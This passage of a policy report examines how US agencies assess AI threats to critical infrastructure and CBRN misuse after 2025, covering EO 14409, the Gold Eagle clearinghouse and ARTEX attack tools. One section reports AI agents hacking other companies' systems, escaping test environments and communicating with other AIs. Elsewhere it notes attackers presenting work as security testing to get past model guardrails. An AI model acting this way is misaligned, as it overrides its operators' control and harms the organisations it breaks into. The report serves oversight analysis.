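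Trump wanted individuals and state and local governments to take more responsibility for preparing for disasters. He also wanted federal policy to move from an "all-hazards approach", which prepares for many kinds of emergency together, to a "risk-informed approach", which puts the most effort into the greatest risks. This change makes estimates of likelihood more important.

The order also called for a National Risk Register within 240 days (by mid-November 2025). The register was to quantify risks to national infrastructure and inform federal budgets, private investment and the work of the intelligence agencies. In principle, the register could supply some of what GAO found missing from the AI assessments.

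The order's wording could limit its value for AI, though. The register is to cover "natural and malign risks", and an accidental AI failure is neither. Officials could include such failures anyway, but the order doesn't require it.

The order required a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, by mid-June 2025. The White House published the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) a year late, in June 2026. It describes the risk register as something still to be implemented, seven months after the register's own deadline.

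The strategy calls for "revising risk assessment requirements" across infrastructure sectors, reducing redundant advisory bodies, and clarifying responsibilities. It does not mention NSM-22 or explain how the requirements should change. The White House could require fewer assessments with or without making each one more useful.

The strategy describes AI as a technology to build and use, including "trustworthy" American AI, but not as a source of risk. The White House also wants officials to base their estimates on "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". This is good advice if it stops an agency from spending its budget on a disaster that nobody can explain. But an official could also use it to dismiss a long blackout caused by a faulty AI system as speculative, because one has never happened, without examining how it might occur.

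The White House's preference for realistic scenarios doesn't cancel the requirement in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act to consider very unlikely ones.

### The advisory bodies

On the day of the revocation, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman dismissed all members of DHS's advisory committees. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* quotes his memorandum, in which he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first.

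A DHS spokesperson said more bluntly in The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* that the department would "no longer tolerate" committees that tried to undermine its national security mission, the president's agenda or Americans' constitutional rights. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson did not name any such committee.

The AI board's members lost their seats on the same day that Trump revoked the order behind the board, but DHS's stated reasons were about advisory committees in general and did not mention AI. Reuters reported that DHS's committees also advised on emergency preparedness, telecommunications and cybersecurity, so the department had not singled out the AI board.

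The board formally existed until 7 March 2025, when the secretary abolished it and seven other bodies, according to DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice cites a February order on reducing the federal bureaucracy.

Losing the board probably did little direct harm to the assessments. The board could only advise, it had no part in the first sector assessments, and DHS had already published the framework it had helped write. The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft can talk to senior officials without a DHS board. The board's civil rights leaders and academics may have lost more, because they have fewer other ways to influence federal AI policy.

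The same notice ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which may matter more for future assessments. The council let companies and officials discuss infrastructure security without the public-meeting rules that apply to most federal advisory committees. Sector agencies rely on companies to report what AI they have installed and what has gone wrong with it. A power company might hesitate to describe an AI failure if a competitor, a customer's lawyer or an attacker could read the minutes.

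Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* that experts and infrastructure operators objected when the administration eliminated the previous framework, apparently this council, in 2025. DHS proposed a replacement in July 2026, 16 months after the council ended. If the replacement gives companies similar protection, the agencies could rebuild much of what they lost, but they would still have missed more than a year of such discussions while AI systems were changing quickly.

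### CISA's staff

CISA coordinated the first sector assessments and led many of them, so it would do much of the work in any new round. But the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures from a congressional hearing on 19 November 2026 reported in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

The administration has argued that restructuring would return CISA to its core duties, particularly defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure. AI risk assessment is arguably part of protecting critical infrastructure, so the stated priorities don't rule it out. The staffing figures don't show how many of the people who left had worked on AI or on the sector assessments.

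In June 2026, CISA was preparing to expand recruitment after a year of cuts and restructuring, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A senior CISA official had just left for the White House cyber office, which led to several temporary changes among CISA's managers.

By late November, the White House was reporting more than 200 new employees in essential jobs and plans for over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk. It had also exempted CISA from hiring limits. But about 600 new people would fill at most about three-fifths of the shortfall of nearly 1,000, and less if that figure already counts the first 200 or if other employees left. New employees would also need time to build relationships with companies and other agencies.

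CISA has continued to give advice on AI since the revocation, including guidance on industrial control systems. Such guidance can help a water utility choose a safer tool, but the government can't learn from it how many utilities use AI or how often the AI fails.

### CWMD

The 2023 order called for a single DHS report on AI and CBRN threats, so CWMD had completed its main task under the order nine months before the revocation. The office has its own basis in law and continued to work. DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics* lists 1,020 operations, training sessions and other events in 2025. CWMD ran sensors for biological attacks in 32 major metropolitan areas, lent detection equipment and staff to local authorities, and trained more than 3,000 emergency workers with real threat material.

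DHS lists no AI work among these activities. This is weak evidence that the work stopped, because the release is about field operations and CWMD's AI report was an analytical project. But DHS also doesn't mention in the release the follow-up work on AI that it promised in 2024.

The figures also measure activity, not results. They show that CWMD was still preparing the country for an attack. That preparation would be useful whether or not the attackers had used AI, so the figures don't show whether the office was still studying how AI might change who could carry out an attack.

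Some of DHS's planning on biological threats now comes from outside CWMD, in the Science and Technology Directorate. *DHS plans 'large investments' in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the directorate wants more sites to test and evaluate equipment, partnerships with industry, and new staff roles to lead the work on biosurveillance, which means watching for signs of disease or a biological attack. This may mean that DHS is moving responsibility away from CWMD, but research offices often develop equipment that other offices later use.

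### Screening synthetic DNA orders

The revocation affected the screening of synthetic DNA more directly. It cancelled the president's instruction that agencies require grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed the federal screening framework. Earlier federal guidance on screening customers did not depend on the 2023 order, but it was voluntary.

In May 2025, Trump issued an order on the safety of biological research that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. He had revoked the order that produced the first version, but he evidently still wanted some form of screening.

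Uncertainty about this rule matters more than a missing sector assessment in one respect, because screening can stop an attacker from obtaining the genetic material for a weapon, while an assessment can only help someone decide what to do. CWMD's reassurance in 2024 depended on such physical obstacles. Without a federal requirement, some suppliers would still screen to protect their reputations. But a customer turned away by one company can try another, so an attacker would need to find only one supplier that screens poorly or not at all.

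## How does the government assess these threats now?

As of December 2026, federal agencies mainly assess AI threats by testing how well new models can hack and by warning the public about attacks already under way. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding how capable a model must be before the government asks for early access to it. The order covers only cyber threats, but a Commerce Department center tests whether models can help with biological and chemical weapons. Nothing appears to have replaced the 2024 sector assessments.

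### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025, six months after the revocation, the White House published an AI Action Plan. It put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the new name for the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. CAISI was also to look for weaknesses in foreign AI systems that American companies might use in critical infrastructure.

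The White House wanted DHS to set up a center for sharing information about AI security threats to infrastructure. CSET had suggested a similar central body. The White House also wanted DHS to advise companies on weaknesses specific to AI. The plan did not bring back yearly sector assessments.

The government has made the most visible progress in testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since agreed to do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. CISA has also published advice on AI, including 2026 guidance on adopting AI agents. It is unclear whether DHS has set up the information-sharing center, which the White House did not mention when it announced a related project in July 2026.

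### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump's order followed Anthropic's April 2026 preview of Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In May, he had declined to sign an earlier draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change in the final order was to cut the government's early access to the most capable models from 90 days to 30.

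*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) takes up three pages in the Federal Register, compared with 36 for the 2023 order. Section 3 requires the Treasury Department, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark for measuring a model's ability to carry out advanced cyber tasks. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director sets the threshold after consulting CISA's director, the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

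This gives DHS a much smaller role than it had under the 2023 order. The NSA is a sensible choice for testing a model's hacking skill, because breaking into foreign computer systems is part of its work. It is less suited to judging how much harm a skilled model could do to a hospital or a water utility, because that depends on how those places work.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. For example, a developer that plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March could give the government access from 30 January, and the public might get the model weeks after the banks do.

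A month is long enough for automated tests but too short for a trial with human participants, such as the eight-week laboratory study of beginners. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum had set the same one-month limit for testing AI models for nuclear risks.

Section 3 expressly does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Elsewhere, the order tells CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. That could help the small banks that Treasury found were falling behind in 2024, if they have staff who can use the tools.

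### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CISA directives on defending civilian federal systems | 2 July 2026 | CISA had issued a directive by early September; it is unclear whether it was on time |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | 2 July 2026 | The White House announced the launch on 14 July |
| Voluntary framework for developers | 1 August 2026 | An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final |
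| Classified benchmark and threshold | 1 August 2026 | No public confirmation of its own |

The agencies roughly met their deadlines. The clearinghouse was 12 days late, going by the launch date in K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), but it was already receiving reports by then. The framework was due on a Saturday. The following Monday, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that it was final, citing an official who gave no details of its contents.

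The agencies produced a framework, but the public still had not seen it in mid-October, so outsiders could not judge whether it was any good. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The Treasury Department manages the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, with CISA and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. According to the White House (2026), the clearinghouse collects reports of flaws from many industries, checks them, and tells defenders which flaws to fix first.

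AI models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. Suppose three companies scan their systems with AI and all find the same flaw in a free software component that thousands of others use. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is meant to recognize the three reports as one flaw, confirm that it is real, and send the details to the component's maintainers. A similar flaw in the logging tool Log4j in 2021 took months of coordinated work to find and fix across all the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would also use models such as Mythos to look for flaws itself.

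In *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley says that Gold Eagle does not replace the existing channels for reporting an actual attack. It also advises companies to check their legal protection before taking part, because a 2015 law that shields people who share such information was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it.

Gold Eagle deals with vulnerabilities, which are only one part of a risk assessment. The order does not require it to publish anything, but if it published yearly figures, such as how many serious flaws it confirmed in each sector and how long repairs took, the sector agencies would have some of the data they lacked in 2024.

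### What agencies say about attacks

On 22 June 2026, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI models capable of serious hacking would soon be widely available. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief by a former intelligence officer quotes their conclusion: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies were concerned that someone without expertise could use these models to run a complex intrusion that once needed a trained team.

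Cyber agencies from the five countries had published joint guidance on AI agents only seven weeks before this warning. The writer could not recall the countries ever issuing a joint public warning before and took the act itself as a sign of alarm, which reads too much into it. The writer also notes that outside experts did not consider the models a wholly new kind of threat, and that the agencies mainly advised doing familiar things faster, such as installing updates.

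By August, the NSA, the FBI, CISA, the Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency were warning that unidentified attackers were using AI against Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run equipment such as pumps. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat" and not a theoretical one. The agencies said AI-written scripts greatly reduced the skill and time an attacker needed.

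SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* lists the sectors most at risk as manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies also mentioned possible "cascading impacts across interconnected systems", but did not estimate how likely these were. The public findings of the 2024 assessments did not include this danger.

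In November the FBI described ARTEX, a free tool that connects to a language model and automates most of an intrusion. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, some attackers went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one case they compromised customers of a single backup service, which gave them a way into more than 2,250 other organizations. Treasury's 2024 report left this problem of shared suppliers largely unexamined.

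CISA followed with an alert on 30 November about ARTEX and similar tools, which it calls agentic offensive frameworks. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure companies. MeriTalk reports that CISA gave no count and did not name the federal agencies affected. CISA's main conclusion was that the tools let attackers work at "greater speed and scale" but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they look for.

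### Were the 2024 forecasts right?

CISA's conclusion closely matches the sector agencies' January 2024 prediction that attackers would use AI to "expand and enhance" their existing methods. The prediction can't be tested for scale, because the agencies gave no figure and CISA has not published a count.

The 2025 Homeland Threat Assessment was more specific, but its forecast has held up less well. DHS expected AI to "incrementally enhance" hackers' abilities that year. That may have been fair for 2025, but getting from a target to privileged access in three hours is hard to call an incremental improvement.

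Attackers can do a lot of damage through greater scale alone. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 2% of the organizations it targets. If it has the staff to target 50 a month, it gets into one. If AI agents let it target 5,000 a month, it gets into 100 with the same methods.

The change in scale also affects who gets attacked. Florian Roth, a security researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and focused on valuable targets. Agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely, he says, so being small or obscure no longer offers much protection. This leaves rural water utilities more exposed, because many have relied on being small or obscure, knowingly or not. John Watters of the security company iCounter told SC Media that a typical utility has one person in charge of everything from email to the controllers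 in the treatment plant.

Because the attacks use familiar methods, familiar defenses are still useful. CISA recommends taking equipment off the open internet, using stronger logins, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. For now, attackers' tools also favor speed over stealth, which gives defenders a better chance of noticing them.

### A register in place of the sector assessments?

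In October 2026, CISA published its strategy, *CISA 2030: Defend, Harden, Prevail*. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA plans to analyze infrastructure data to decide where to send help, and to support the White House's National Risk Register. Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* adds that CISA wants to lead national analysis on securing new technologies, including superintelligence.

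Neither account of the strategy mentions new sector assessments of AI or says that the register will replace them. But the register could easily replace them in practice while National Security Memorandum 22 is on hold. The White House has said that it wants to revise assessment requirements, and officials may see little reason to produce 16 sector documents if one register covers the same material.

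A sector assessment would draw on people who know the sector and start from the systems companies have installed. A register would compare a list of national risks, so someone would have to estimate how likely each one is, which almost none of the 2024 assessments did. But a utility could not tell from a single entry for "AI-assisted attack on water systems" which of its own systems to worry about. The entry's accuracy would also depend on evidence, much of which would have to come from the sectors.

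It would probably be best to use both, with sector agencies supplying ranges and reasons and the White House comparing them. The timing would allow this, since DHS has promised its guidance on likelihood by the end of March 2027 and CISA's plan for carrying out the strategy is due about a month later, 180 days after publication. The register, already overdue, was evidently still in progress in October 2026.

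Accidents may have lost the most attention in the change. Executive Order 14409, Gold Eagle and the recent alerts all concern attacks, and the register does not have to include accidental AI failures. MeriTalk reported on 2 December that the transportation secretary blamed a badly configured router for a recent nationwide halt to airline traffic. A faulty AI system could cause similar disruption without any attacker.

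### Agents that acted without authorization

OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their own AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described incidents at three major AI companies in which agents escaped closed test environments and exchanged information with other AI systems. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* reports his view that agents rather than people may increasingly carry out large cyberattacks.

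These incidents fit the first half of the definition of loss of control, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions. Whether the operators could reliably stop the agents is a separate question, and it matters more for judging how close the incidents came to catastrophe.

It is unclear whether DHS has assessed the incidents. CISA's November alert does not cover them because it is about people who use agents as weapons. The joint guidance of May 2026 comes closer to covering them. Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* lists five kinds of risk from the guidance, including agents that pursue goals in unintended ways and failures that spread across networks of agents. CISA recommends limiting what agents may do and keeping them away from sensitive systems. This advice is useful to a power company that wants to install an agent, but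 it does not help the company estimate the chance that an AI developer's agent will break in from outside.

The task of assessing these threats may now belong to another body. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. It is to review how agencies learn of AI-related breaches and system failures and recommend how the government could respond better, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Defense Department and the federal personnel office, but none from DHS. Stan (2026) wrote in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that by mid-October the force was telling AI companies to report incidents.

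The force must report in February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what role the government should play. That could become the broadest federal assessment of AI since the revocation. But it may not look hard at the risks, because it is also supposed to keep America ahead, and Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Clayton has argued that staying ahead helps with the risks, since the country that is first will be better able to deal with them. This is true of dangers from rivals, but moving faster gives developers less time to find out why their own agents misbehave.

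The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September deals with the problem more directly. The companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their AI systems function as intended, and to work to keep those systems from getting into other systems in unintended ways.

### Who covers CBRN misuse?

The government assesses biological and chemical threats mainly through CAISI. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers cover biological, chemical and cyber risks. The Energy Department has the expertise and secret information to test for nuclear risks. Developers also classify their own models by risk, though they choose the thresholds.

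Executive Order 14409 adds nothing to the assessment of biological threats, because a model qualifies as a covered frontier model only through its cyber capabilities. The most capable general models may well be strong in both hacking and biology, so the government would probably see them anyway. But a specialized protein-design tool could be very useful to someone designing a toxin and have no hacking ability, in which case it would never reach the NSA's threshold. Its developer would have to approach CAISI separately, and many such tools come from universities, not from the companies with agreements.

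CAISI's testing also covers only part of what CWMD assessed in 2024. CWMD also considered laboratories, data, gaps in the law and, at least in outline, who might attack. No agency is publicly known to have repeated that broader assessment, although the models have improved greatly and Callahan's estimate of three to five years for the physical step puts it as early as 2027.

### A voluntary system that is partly secret

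Supporters like the order because it gives the government early notice of dangerous models without letting it hold them back. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut from 90 days to 30 "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he expected the framework to apply only to models with a real jump in cyber ability. Victoria Espinel of the Business Software Alliance, which represents software and AI companies, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

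Critics doubt that it is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, ending public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these actions amount to licensing because companies that saw what happened to Anthropic will be reluctant to refuse the government's requests.

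The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies but less so in claiming that the export controls contradict the order. The order's bar on licensing applies only to what section 3 authorizes, and the Commerce Department imposed the controls under a different law. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a licensing system without a statute anyway. The bar therefore protected developers less than it seemed to.

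Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes the more basic complaint that the decision on Anthropic's models apparently followed a report from Amazon about a way around their safeguards, rather than formal tests or agreed thresholds. The agencies had not yet finished the benchmark, which might make such decisions less arbitrary. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether it does, because officials could widen or narrow the review without public notice, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* that a president could use the system against companies he dislikes.

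The order describes only the benchmark as classified, and there is a good case for keeping it secret, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published tasks. But the order doesn't require the White House to hide the framework, which presumably contains ordinary rules about who submits what, when, and how officials protect it. The White House could publish those rules without revealing any test questions.

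The system is also unlikely to cover Chinese models, a gap that neither side says much about. Their developers are unlikely to give the NSA 30 days of early access. Yet the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly ran Chinese models, above all cheap ones from DeepSeek that showed no noticeable guardrails when the attackers presented their work as security testing. Even a perfect review of American models would affect these attacks only by giving defenders better tools.

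Defenders would need staff as well as tools. In May 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer questioned whether DHS and CISA could still coordinate with states and cities after funding cuts, and asked for a plan by 1 July, according to CyberScoop's *Sen. Schumer seeks DHS plan on AI cyber coordination*. A Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee said in December that Democrats, who take control of the House in January 2027, would try to reverse cuts and speed up the hiring of security staff. More staff would help CISA respond to attacks, but Congress would need to write a separate requirement to make the agencies assess AI risks in each sector again.
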